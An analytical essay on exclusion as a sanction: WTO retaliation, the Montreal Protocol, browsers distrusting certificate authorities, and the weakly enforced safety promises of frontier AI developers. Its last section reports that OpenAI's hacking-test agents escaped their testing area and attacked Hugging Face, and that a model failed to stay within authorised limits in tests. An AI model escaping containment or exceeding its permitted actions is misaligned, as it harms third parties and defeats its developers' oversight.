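The first is whether to make exclusion mandatory, which helps when it is expensive for the states that carry it out. The UN Security Council called for a voluntary arms embargo against South Africa in 1963 and made it compulsory only in 1977. In 1992 it required all states to impose aviation, arms and diplomatic sanctions on Libya, which was suspected of involvement in the bombing of two airliners, one over Lockerbie in Scotland and one over Niger. Hathaway and Shapiro credit the wide participation with Libya's eventual surrender of the suspects, though the Council was still demanding them in 1998. Even when sanctions are mandatory, someone has to enforce the obligation against governments that ignore it.

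A government may also be too quick to accuse a trading partner of a breach, because manufacturers who compete with imports welcome any excuse for a tariff. Drafters can guard against this by requiring adjudication, in which a neutral body must find a breach before anyone retaliates. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has this rule, whereas France and the United States each acted on its own judgment.

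Another safeguard is to require that any response be proportionate to the harm, as international law did in the air dispute. The International Coffee Organization has no such limit. Its council can expel a member for a serious breach, which ends all the member's privileges at once.

The fourth choice is whether to withhold the same kind of benefit that the offender denied to others. This works for mail, because members of the Universal Postal Union can stop exchanging post with a state that refuses to carry other countries' post. But no state would answer torture with torture, so the European Convention on Human Rights relies on the threat of expulsion from the Council of Europe, which gives its members many other benefits. Drafters can also create a benefit so that there is something to withdraw. For example, states that accept nuclear inspections can get technical help from the International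 Atomic Energy Agency. The agency cut off North Korea's help in June 1994, but North Korea evidently valued nuclear weapons more than the help and built them anyway.

The last choice is whether to involve states that the breach did not harm. Hathaway and Shapiro think the pressure on Libya would have been minimal if only the United Kingdom, Chad and Niger had imposed sanctions. But sanctions by more states do more damage if the accusation is false, so treaties that involve third parties nearly always require a ruling first. The convention on trade in endangered species is an exception. Member states must turn back any listed plant or animal that lacks the right papers, and a customs officer can check the papers without a judge.

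These choices allow 32 combinations, but Hathaway and Shapiro found real examples of only eight. The WTO and the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that protects the ozone layer, differ on every choice except adjudication.

| | WTO retaliation | Suspension under the Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Do members have to take part? | No | Yes |
| Does someone have to find a breach first? | Yes | Yes |
| Do they withhold the same kind of benefit? | Usually | No |
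| Must the penalty match the harm? | Yes | No |
| Who carries it out? | The injured state | All members |

### How a trade ruling leads to retaliation

WTO members promise to limit their tariffs and other trade barriers. A state that thinks another has broken this promise must first try to negotiate, and can then ask for a panel to hear the case. If it wins and the loser does not comply by a deadline, the winner can ask to retaliate. An arbitrator may decide how much retaliation to allow, and the winner can then raise its own barriers against the loser up to that limit.

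Indonesia went through most of these steps in a dispute over European Union rules on palm-oil biofuels. It complained in 2019, and in early 2025 a panel found that the EU was discriminating in how it applied its rules. The EU had until 24 February 2026 to comply. EFE's *Indonesia solicita a OMC medidas compensatorias de la UE* reports that in March Indonesia asked to impose retaliation worth $2.8 billion to $5.6 billion a year, and that the WTO referred the amount to an arbitrator.

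On 10 April, three weeks after Indonesia's request, the EU amended its rules. It objected that Indonesia no longer had grounds to retaliate, according to its diplomatic service's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (EEAS, 2026). By June the two had agreed on a procedure for continuing the dispute, according to EIN Presswire's *Panel to review Indian measures on solar, IT goods*, and the EU said that the arbitration over the amount of retaliation would have to be suspended. The timing of the amendment is what one would expect if the threat had worked, but the EU had probably begun drafting it earlier, because of the ruling or the deadline.

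Proportional retaliation does not always deter a breach. Suppose a trade barrier costs foreign exporters 100 a year and is worth 130 a year to the government that imposes it, perhaps because the protected industry employs many voters. If retaliation costs that government 100, it still gains 30. In the law-merchant model, by contrast, damages had to cost a cheat at least as much as he had gained. Some governments tolerate an adverse ruling for a very long time. The agenda for the WTO's May 2026 meeting lists the 245th addendum to an American report on complying with a copyright ruling.

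A small state may also win the right to retaliate but find it too harmful to use. Antigua, a Caribbean island state, won a case against American restrictions on internet gambling sites. The arbitrator allowed it to suspend American intellectual property rights worth up to $21 million a year, much less than it had asked for. By 2011 Antigua had not done so. The United States supplied 58 per cent of Antigua's imports in 2007, bought nearly a quarter of its exports and provided for its security. Hathaway and Shapiro conclude that Antigua had far more to lose than to gain from retaliating.

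### Appeals into the void

A state that loses before a panel can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has seven seats. WTO members fill the seats by consensus, so any one member can block appointments. The United States has done so, arguing that the body's past rulings created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to. As a result, the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019.

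A loser can therefore appeal to a body that has no judges, which trade lawyers call appealing "into the void". The appeal stops the ruling from taking effect, so the winner does not get permission to retaliate. In effect, the state that broke the rules decides whether anyone may punish it. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reported that the United States itself made such an appeal in February 2026, after a panel ruled on some of its tax credits.

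Losing governments do not always use this escape. Lester wrote in *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis* that they had appealed most panel rulings into the void, but the latest figures are more encouraging. In September 2026 the director of the WTO's legal division counted 25 such appeals in total, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). Four came in the past year, when three other disputes were resolved and three were settled. The director said many countries had chosen not to appeal so that their disputes could move forward. The EU, for example, changed its palm-oil rules, although it could have appealed and left Indonesia with nothing. A government that expects to bring its own cases has some reason to comply when it loses.

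In 2020 a group of members that included the EU, China and Brazil also set up an interim substitute, under which an arbitrator hears appeals when both sides belong to the arrangement. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports that members have brought 55 new cases despite the paralysis, and that the WTO's head called it a myth that the system does not function. Governments evidently still find it useful to complain, but the number of cases does not measure whether the losers comply.

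On 24 November 2026, 132 WTO members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the empty seats on the Appellate Body, and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). At the same meeting, the United States opposed Brazil's first request for a panel on American tariffs of 25 and 12.5 per cent, which it had imposed after its own investigations into Brazilian policies. Adjudication is supposed to stop a government from judging its own case in this way. Even if Brazil eventually gets a panel and wins, the United States can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

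### The ozone treaty's ban on trade with outsiders

A state that belongs to the WTO gets better access to other members' markets, so it has something to lose. Protecting the ozone layer, however, also benefits countries that stay out of the treaty and keep polluting. The Montreal Protocol, adopted in 1987, therefore added a benefit only for members. Members had to limit their production and use of listed ozone-depleting chemicals, such as the chlorofluorocarbons once common in refrigerators. They could trade these chemicals with each other but had to ban trade in them with non-members.

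In theory, the ban becomes more powerful as more countries join. Suppose a country buys these chemicals from ten others, and joining the treaty would cost it 40 a year because the substitutes are more expensive. Each supplier that joins stops selling to it, which costs it 10 a year. With three suppliers in the treaty, it loses 30 a year and is still better off outside, but with five it loses 50 and is better off joining. Once it joins, the remaining outsiders can no longer buy from it either.

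Hathaway and Shapiro say that the ban encouraged countries to join, but they do not estimate by how much. Every country has now ratified the protocol, according to KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*. This is consistent with the ban having worked, but the protocol's Multilateral Fund also gave poorer countries a reason to join by helping to pay for their switch to other chemicals. Universal ratification therefore does not show how much the ban contributed. It would help to know whether the countries that depended most on imported chemicals joined earlier than others, and whether they joined before the fund could help them.

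Every country now belongs to the original treaty, so its ban on trading with non-members no longer excludes anyone. Members can still lose their trading rights under the protocol as punishment, but friendlier talks aimed at bringing them back into compliance come first. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) puts the phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99.5 per cent.

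The protocol's current task is to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the old chemicals. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, countries agreed to cut HFC use by 80 per cent by 2047. Almost all countries have ratified the amendment, according to Tehran Times' *MOP38*, though Iran has not. Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that nearly all members met their first targets and that world production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023.

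Countries' reports of their emissions of HFC-23, one of these gases, do not match estimates from atmospheric measurements. Such measurements can show that some country is under-reporting, but members need to know which one before they can suspend its trading rights. The treaty's rewards are also shrinking. In November 2026 the members agreed to give the Multilateral Fund $695 million for 2027–2029, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). That is over a quarter less than the $965 million for the previous three years.

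### Dependence and power

Hathaway and Shapiro concede that exclusion works only on a state that has benefits to lose. Burma, their example, was already so isolated in 2011 that other countries had little left to withdraw. They also concede that exclusion favours the powerful. The more a state contributes to an arrangement, the more its partners lose by shutting it out, so they may prefer to overlook what it has done. One reader of their summary of the argument asked whether anyone would have thrown the United States out of the Universal Postal Union for invading Iraq, or whether only countries like Kenya would be treated that way.

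In Opinio Juris' *Comment on Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro Outcasting*, the EU law scholar Miguel Maduro accepted that exclusion could be effective, but thought people would be afraid to live in a country that enforced its laws this way, because punishment would be unpredictable and would not apply equally to everyone.

Maduro also disagreed with Hathaway and Shapiro about where exclusion gets its force. They hold that a treaty can take away only the benefits it created, so a state that refuses to join gives up those benefits and keeps its sovereignty. Maduro replied that the force comes from interdependence, because states are affected by each other's decisions whether or not they sign a treaty, and a state that stays out has no say in the rules. The Montreal Protocol fits his account well. Its members created the trade ban, but the ban could hurt only countries that already needed chemicals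 from abroad.

He expected exclusion to become more effective as states came to depend on each other more. That seems right for states that depend on each other about equally. But Antigua depended heavily on the United States, which hardly depended on Antigua. Closer ties of that kind make the weaker state easier to punish without helping it to punish anyone.

Finally, Hathaway and Shapiro concede that exclusion sometimes needs force. Under a treaty on pollution from ships, a port can forbid an unsafe tanker to sail, but the crew may leave anyway unless someone physically stops them. Force is unnecessary when the excluded party needs others to act. A state cannot make foreign postal workers deliver its letters, so they can exclude it by refusing to deliver them.

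## Web browsers that stop trusting certificate authorities

Browser makers have the leverage that Antigua lacked. With a software update, they can shut a certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites, out of most of its market.

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor intercepting the connection. The site presents a certificate, a file that ties its web address to a public key, and the browser uses this key to check that the site holds the matching private key. A company called a *certificate authority* issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the address, and signs it with its own private key. Most authorities lock away their main, or "root", key and use it only to approve intermediate keys, which sign the certificates that customers buy.

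Anyone can make a certificate, so a browser accepts only those that trace back to a root on its list of trusted roots, called a root store. Chrome's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) warns that visitors may see an error page if a site's certificate comes from an authority not on the list. Few businesses would buy a certificate that scares away their customers. The most important lists belong to Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft. Each is a *gatekeeper*, a party that controls access to something others need and can withdraw it. The companies that supply AI developers with chips and cloud computing are also gatekeepers.

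### What an authority promises

Browser makers have to be strict because an authority can usually issue a certificate for almost any web address, as ITLDC's *When a Certificate Authority Loses Public Trust* explains. A careless authority in one country can therefore endanger a bank in another country, even if the bank has never dealt with that authority.

Authorities and browser makers agree on minimum standards, the Baseline Requirements, through the CA/Browser Forum. An authority promises to check who controls an address, to submit to regular outside audits and to report its own mistakes in public. It also promises to revoke, or cancel, faulty certificates within 24 hours if someone has stolen the private key, and within five days for most other faults. Each browser maker can add its own rules.

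Certificate authorities are more tempted to miss the deadlines for revoking certificates than to break any other promise. If a customer doesn't replace a revoked certificate in time, visitors may be unable to reach the customer's site. An authority that meets the deadline therefore annoys its paying customers to protect web users, who pay it nothing.

### DigiNotar: out within days

In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and made false certificates for Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and others. According to ITLDC, Mozilla first reported more than 200 false certificates and a later investigation found 531, but DigiNotar's records were too poor to establish the total. Somebody used one of the certificates to intercept the connections of Gmail users in Iran.

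DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and revoked some of the certificates without telling the browser makers. They found out in late August, after an Iranian user reported a warning in Chrome, and stopped trusting DigiNotar within days. Mozilla gave the company's silence as one of its reasons. At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla at first exempted the certificates that DigiNotar had issued for government sites, but it dropped the exemption when an investigation cast doubt on those too. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September.

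The browser makers could not spare DigiNotar's honest customers because nobody could list all the false certificates. They also needed no special incentive to punish DigiNotar, since continuing to trust it would have put their own users at risk.

### Symantec: too many customers to cut off at once

Symantec was a much larger authority which, by Google's figures, had issued more than 30 per cent of the valid certificates on the web in 2015. That year Google found that Symantec's staff had made test certificates for Google's addresses without permission. In response, Google required Symantec to enter all its new certificates in public logs from June 2016.

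These logs are part of a system called Certificate Transparency. Anyone can search them, and nobody can quietly delete an entry. In January 2017 an outside researcher, Andrew Ayer, searched the logs and found more certificates that Symantec should not have issued. Symantec's inquiry began with 127 certificates. In March, Google said the number had grown to at least 30,000, because Symantec had not properly supervised the partners who issued certificates in its name. Symantec called Google's claims "exaggerated and misleading" and said only the 127 were faulty.

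After months of public argument, Google settled on a long timetable. Another authority had to take over issuing Symantec's new certificates by December 2017. Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's oldest certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October. Mozilla postponed its last step because more than 1 per cent of the million most popular sites had still not replaced their Symantec certificates.

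Symantec meanwhile sold its certificate business to a rival, DigiCert, for $950 million and a stake of about 30 per cent in the buyer. DigiNotar's owner got nothing comparable. Symantec fared better partly because no attacker had taken over its systems, but its size also helped. The long timetable for withdrawing trust protected websites and left Symantec with a customer base it could sell.

### Distrusting only new certificates

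Browser makers had already looked for ways to exclude an authority without breaking its customers' sites. In 2015 CNNIC, a Chinese authority, gave an Egyptian company the power to issue certificates, and the company made several for Google's addresses. Google (2015) wrote that CNNIC had delegated its authority to "an organization that was not fit to hold it". According to Virus Bulletin's *Google 'suspends' CNNIC from Chrome's certificate store* (2015), Google removed CNNIC from its list of trusted authorities but made a second list of certificates CNNIC had already issued, so that Chrome would still accept them.

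A browser can more simply reject certificates issued after a cut-off date, but the authority writes the date on each certificate and can lie about it. According to Tom's Hardware's *WoSign, StartCom Certificates Won't Work In Chrome 61 And Beyond*, the Chinese authority WoSign backdated certificates to get around a ban on an outdated security method. Google stopped trusting WoSign and StartCom, a related authority, in Chrome.

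Chrome now takes a certificate's date from the logs. A log gives the authority a signed receipt for each certificate, and Chrome uses the date on the earliest one. The authority cannot backdate a receipt without the help of whoever runs the log.

Suppose an authority has 300,000 certificates in use, each valid for 200 days, with renewals spread evenly over the year. On the day after the cut-off, every site still works. Each day, about 1,500 customers reach their renewal date and buy from another authority. The authority loses all its new sales immediately, while its customers only have to change supplier a little sooner than they might have otherwise.

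Shorter certificate lifetimes make this kind of exclusion take effect faster. TechRadar's *Why October 1, 2026, could be the day*, written by an executive at the certificate authority Sectigo, notes that the maximum lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026. An excluded authority's last certificates therefore expire in under seven months, compared with 13 before.

### Entrust: removed for breaking promises

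In March 2024 Entrust, an established North American certificate authority, learned that more than 20,000 of its certificates lacked a required link to its policies. The mistake did not obviously endanger web users, and Entrust at first declined to revoke the certificates. Mozilla then compiled a long list of Entrust's failures from that spring. According to SoylentNews' *Chrome will distrust CA certificates from Entrust later this year*, Mozilla's community harshly criticized Entrust's first reply, and the company then admitted procedural failures.

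Entrust promised to do better, but the Chrome team told the public forum for certificate authorities that the new commitments were "reminiscent of those from the past", which had not produced the necessary improvements. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced in June that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from the autumn, and Google later moved the date to 12 November. Mozilla set its cut-off for the end of that month.

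Google cited six years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve, not a known attack. An authority that cannot replace certificates quickly after a harmless error is unlikely to do so after a theft. This helps justify ending a company's business over missing links, even though the penalty looks disproportionate to the harm they did. Entrust also made its other promises less believable by choosing which deadlines to respect.

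Entrust said it was disappointed and that it remained committed to the business. In early 2025, it sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, according to Biometric Update's *eMudhra cryptographic failure raises questions about digital identity trust*.

Entrust could not keep its place by paying a penalty like the readmission penalty in the numerical example. An excluded authority can apply again, but by the time it qualifies, its customers have gone elsewhere. StartCom tried to regain its place for about a year and then gave up.

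### Chunghwa Telecom, Netlock and eMudhra

Less than a year after the Entrust announcement, Google excluded two more authorities, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. SecurityWeek reports that Chrome would reject any certificate they issued after 31 July 2025, because of "patterns of concerning behavior observed over the past year". If Entrust's exclusion was meant to deter other authorities from misbehaving, it did not deter these two enough. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI*, a blog post about the decision, criticizes some authorities for repeatedly failing to learn that they must make the web safer to justify their place.

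Browser makers sometimes remove an old root because their rules have changed, rather than to punish the authority that runs it. In an incident report on Mozilla Bugzilla, the Spanish authority Firmaprofesional accepted that Chrome would phase out one of its roots on 30 September 2026, without asking for an exemption.

The next case, an emergency, began in April 2025, when eMudhra, an Indian authority, created 16 intermediate keys. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reports that one line in a homemade script shortened eight of the private keys to numbers below 256, so anyone could find them by trying each number. The certificates were public for about 18 months and passed two audits.

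On 17 October 2026 an outside researcher called Wayne proved the flaw by signing a message with each of the eight keys. Jackson writes in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that Mozilla received the report at 20:06 and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59. Chrome blocked them the same day, and Apple and Microsoft followed within the next three days.

eMudhra announced on 22 October that it would stop selling website certificates worldwide. *India's eMudhra exits website security business after flaws trigger global alarm* puts that business at 1 per cent of its revenue, yet the same report says its shares fell 40 per cent in two days. Investors evidently thought the damage to its name would spread to the other 99 per cent.

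The company had also said that its other eight keys were safe. It then found that they had passed through a computer's ordinary memory, outside the hardware meant to protect them, and revoked their certificates as well. The Chrome Root Program complained in *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) that eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the risk was limited to the known weak keys. Chrome therefore stopped accepting new certificates under eMudhra's remaining root after 16 November.

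eMudhra was by then in its last period as a website authority. But thousands of its customers still relied on certificates it had already issued. Chrome warned that it might block these sooner if eMudhra stopped following the rules. This threat could still work if eMudhra cared about those customers or about its reputation in its other businesses.

The sanction was hard on the customers, who had done nothing wrong. *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026) reports that American customers with about 30,800 certificates moved from one eMudhra root to another in October. In November InCommon, which supplies certificates to American universities and was probably the customer involved, switched to a different authority. It asked its members to replace their certificates by the end of 16 November, less than a week after its announcement.

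### Who catches a bad authority?

In these cases outsiders often noticed what auditors had missed. A browser user exposed DigiNotar, a researcher reading the logs found Symantec's errors, and Wayne found eMudhra's weak keys. Authorities have to explain their mistakes in public threads, so anyone can follow the argument. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026) had 83 followers within a week. One commenter asked eMudhra why it had not cited possible key theft as its reason for revoking the second group of certificates.

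Certificate authorities also have a reason to watch each other, because they gain customers when a competitor is excluded. A merchant who joins a boycott, by contrast, usually loses business. After Google's decision on Entrust in 2024, eMudhra's *Entrust SSL Certificates are Distrusted by Google Chrome* invited Entrust's customers to try eMudhra's service. Rivals also have a reason to exaggerate each other's faults, so it helps to argue about those faults in public, where others can check the evidence.

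Logs also have limits, because they show which certificates an authority has issued but not whether it has protected its keys. Even Sectigo, which had countersigned some of eMudhra's weak certificates, did not notice the flaw. The logs were more useful for measuring the damage. The New Indian Express' *How a flaw in eMudhra’s digital keys raised concerns over internet security* (2026) reports that, according to Google, no website certificates signed with the weak keys had appeared in the logs. Since the main browsers reject unlogged certificates, attackers probably did not use the keys against people using those browsers. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) points out that many other programs do not check the logs, so nobody knows whether attackers used the keys against those programs.

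Such programs also weaken the exclusion. Some devices rarely or never update their lists and may go on trusting an authority years after Chrome has dropped it. This hardly helps the authority, because website owners need certificates that work in the main browsers. But it leaves the owners of those devices exposed to any bad certificates the authority issues.

### Could a browser remove the largest authority?

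Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates, serves hundreds of millions of websites. In 2020 it found a bug that affected about three million certificates, which it had to revoke within five days. It revoked more than half but left over a million in place to avoid breaking the sites that used them, and browser makers continued to trust it.

Browsers stopped trusting Entrust after it missed revocation deadlines for far fewer certificates, which makes Let's Encrypt's treatment look lenient. But Let's Encrypt reported its bug promptly, fixed it within hours and issued certificates that lasted only 90 days, while Entrust had a history of similar failures. One lapse by a well-run authority therefore doesn't prove that browsers were lenient because of its size. The case does show that an authority with enough customers can miss a deadline because meeting it would hurt too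 many people. A browser maker would face the same problem if it wanted to remove that authority.

Cut-off dates make such a removal less daunting, as does software that renews certificates automatically and can switch to another authority. But other authorities would have to take over the excluded one's work within months, and no browser maker has tried removing an authority as large as Let's Encrypt.

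Google's test also favours large authorities. According to the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025), an authority must provide value to Chrome's users that exceeds the risk of keeping it. An authority that serves mainly one small country benefits few of those users, while a false certificate from it could endanger all of them. The reasoning is sound, but it means a small authority can lose its place for conduct that a browser maker would tolerate in a large one.

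### Judges with interests of their own

Google and Mozilla each have some connection with a competitor of the certificate authorities they judge. Google runs its own authority, which it announced in January 2017, two months before it proposed to act against Symantec. Mozilla helped found another, Let's Encrypt.

The evidence that this has affected their decisions is weak. Symantec's certificate business went to DigiCert and Entrust's went to Sectigo, not to Google, and Mozilla also decided to exclude Entrust. Google has a stronger interest in keeping Chrome safe than in selling certificates, since most certificates are now free. Still, Chrome is by far the most popular browser, so Google's decision alone is usually enough to end an authority's certificate business.

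Google can also change the rules by itself. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, it announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would reject certificates from authorities that use a common type of key, because Google wants the web to adopt stronger encryption faster. DigiCert, one of the largest authorities, has been moving its customers to newer roots because Chrome will allow each authority only two roots from September 2027.

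An excluded authority cannot appeal to an independent body. The browser maker writes the policy, investigates the breach and decides the penalty. Even the New York diamond dealers' club does not leave the penalty to the injured party. Symantec won a slower timetable, but only by persuading the company that was accusing it. The authority also bears the burden of proof, and eMudhra could not show that its remaining keys were safe. A neutral tribunal would protect authorities from mistakes and bias, but it would have been much too slow for a case like eMudhra's, in which every hour of delay gave attackers more time. An appeal after an emergency block, or before a cut-off like Entrust's, would put users at less risk.

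Certificate authorities could try suing, but browser makers are less exposed to American antitrust law than the dress designers were, as long as they do not agree on whom to exclude. Browser makers share information about incidents but announce their decisions separately. After eMudhra's second group of revocations, Google and Mozilla let older certificates expire, while Microsoft planned to remove all ten of eMudhra's remaining roots.

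### Governments that overrule browsers

In 2019 the government of Kazakhstan told people to install a state root certificate on their devices, which would have let it read their encrypted traffic. A browser normally respects a root that its user has chosen to install, but Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked this one. All three are based in California, and Kazakhstan had little power over them. The block list in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, still refers to the case.

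Article 45 of the European Union's eIDAS regulation on digital identity, as revised in 2024, requires browsers to recognise a special class of website certificates and display the owner's identity. National supervisors decide which authorities may issue them. During the negotiations over the revision, hundreds of security researchers warned that it could force browsers to trust authorities they considered unsafe, and that a government could use such an authority to spy on people's traffic.

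The final text is a compromise. A browser maker may act against particular certificates if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity, but it must notify the European Commission and the national supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and lets the certificates keep their status, it can ask the browser maker to restore them. The law gives excluded authorities an outside review they otherwise lack, but a government runs that review and may want to protect a domestic company.

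According to a recital, which explains the law but creates no duties of its own, browser makers remain free to secure web traffic as they think best. They might display a site owner's identity from an approved certificate while relying on their own list of trusted authorities to secure the connection. DigiNotar would have been an easy case under these rules, because attackers had used its false certificates. An authority with Entrust's record would be a harder case, because a history of missed deadlines may not count as a breach of any particular certificate.

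## What AI developers lose when they break a safety promise

*Frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have made many public safety promises since 2023. Few of those promises come with a penalty for breaking them, or with anyone who can impose one as a browser maker can.

### What six companies signed in September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reports that Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and representatives of Microsoft also came to the White House that day, but their names are not among the signatures.

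Townhall's *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (2026) sets out the four layers of "controls and audits" that each company should have:

1. Controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. These should cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should stop the models from hacking into other systems.
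2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and has problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

According to the National Law Review, the accord names no penalty and no agency to supervise the companies. It also does not specify who counts as independent, what an auditor must test or whether the public will see the results. If an auditor finds a serious problem, the directors will hear of it, but the accord does not set out what they should do next. The original text also had no deadlines.

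The accord's wording is also loose. A former staff member of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, examined it in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. By law, CFIUS's agreements with companies to reduce such risks must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord says "we believe each company should" have the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could prove that a company had broken a promise worded that way. The companies used "will" only when they promised to meet regularly to set standards.

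Some dates came later. On 3 December, members of Trump's AI task force met representatives of the six companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January. The report names no auditor and mentions no penalty for missing a date. The dates are still an improvement because an outsider can now tell whether a company has hired an auditor on time, although it is as hard as before to tell whether the auditor is any good.

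### A useful start or a toothless one?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave the accord a qualified welcome. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, though he thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The National Law Review saw some advantages in the design. Detailed technical rules could soon be out of date, whereas a duty to have working controls and have them independently tested may last longer. A board committee also takes the decision away from managers who may be in a hurry to release a model. The accord also says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

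Townhall, a conservative outlet, predicted that the market would enforce the accord, because a company that releases unsafe AI risks lawsuits, lost customers and an investor backlash. This is the threat of lost business that Klein and Leffler described, applied to AI. Townhall gave no example of the threat working.

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, called the accord "laughably toothless" in WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026). Congressman Ro Khanna liked the idea of independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency rather than to company leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). His point matters because the companies will choose and pay their own auditors, who could lose future business by being too strict.

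AI Central's blog post *Incumbent Advantage* makes a different complaint, claiming that every signatory already had all four layers and had spent September publicly asking for stricter rules. If Congress later writes the layers into law, the post argues, the signatories will comply at once, while smaller rivals will have to pay for auditors and committees they do not yet have.

The post offers little evidence about what each company already did. But if it is right, the accord is hardly a commitment, since a company has no temptation to break a promise to carry on as before. The promise would matter only if a company wanted to cut back, for example to release a model sooner.

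### What earlier promises cost to break

The Biden administration had obtained a longer set of voluntary commitments in 2023. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), 15 companies made them that year and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models before release, share information about risks and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy.

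*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that made the commitments. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of them scored zero.

These scores measure only what companies disclosed, because outsiders could not see anything else. A company that guards its weights well might not say how, for fear of helping thieves. So a zero does not prove that a company broke its promise, but it does mean that outsiders could not tell whether it had, and customers who cannot tell have no reason to leave.

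At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company was supposed to state in its policy which risks it would consider intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below an intolerable level. By March 2025, 20 companies had signed, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 with such policies. Because the promise to publish had a date and a visible result, it was easy to see which companies were late, but they faced no penalty.

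Google published its policy, but when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it did not publish a safety report on the model until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them. The letter was embarrassing, but the signatories had no business with Google that they could withdraw.

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 and openly dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

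A pause hurts a company most when a rival is close behind, so the change removed the promise in the situation where Anthropic would be most tempted to break it. Anthropic could reply that a pause by one company does little good if a less careful rival carries on. That is a serious argument, but it was equally true when the company made the pledge.

No loss of customers or investors has been documented as a result of the change. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that eight months later Anthropic applied to sell its shares to the public. This tells us little about how people would react to a secret breach, because Anthropic announced the change. Unlike the Icelandic outlaw or the expelled diamond dealer, Anthropic could also change the rule that bound it.

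### Who punished OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Hundreds of them escaped the testing area and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack was an accident, and OpenAI gained nothing from it. But customers who rely on a company's promise to be careful cannot easily tell bad luck from carelessness, so one might expect the company's reputation to suffer either way.

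News coverage of the breach names no customer, supplier, insurer or investor that dropped OpenAI because of it. Some penalties may have gone unreported, because companies rarely announce why they did not renew a contract, and an insurer could raise its price privately. Still, OpenAI did not lose customers quickly and publicly, as certificate authorities did.

The best-documented staff departure that autumn was at another company, Anthropic, where the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in early September and warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His warning was about the whole industry, and the reports do not connect his resignation to any specific broken promise.

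OpenAI lost time by pausing its own work. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In September, after another incident, it again paused training of its latest models and shelved a model planned for October that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. These pauses were self-restraint rather than a sanction, since OpenAI decided when to stop and when it was safe to restart. It may have been trying to head off stricter laws or angry customers, in which case fear of a sanction contributed to the pauses, but nobody outside the company can measure how much.

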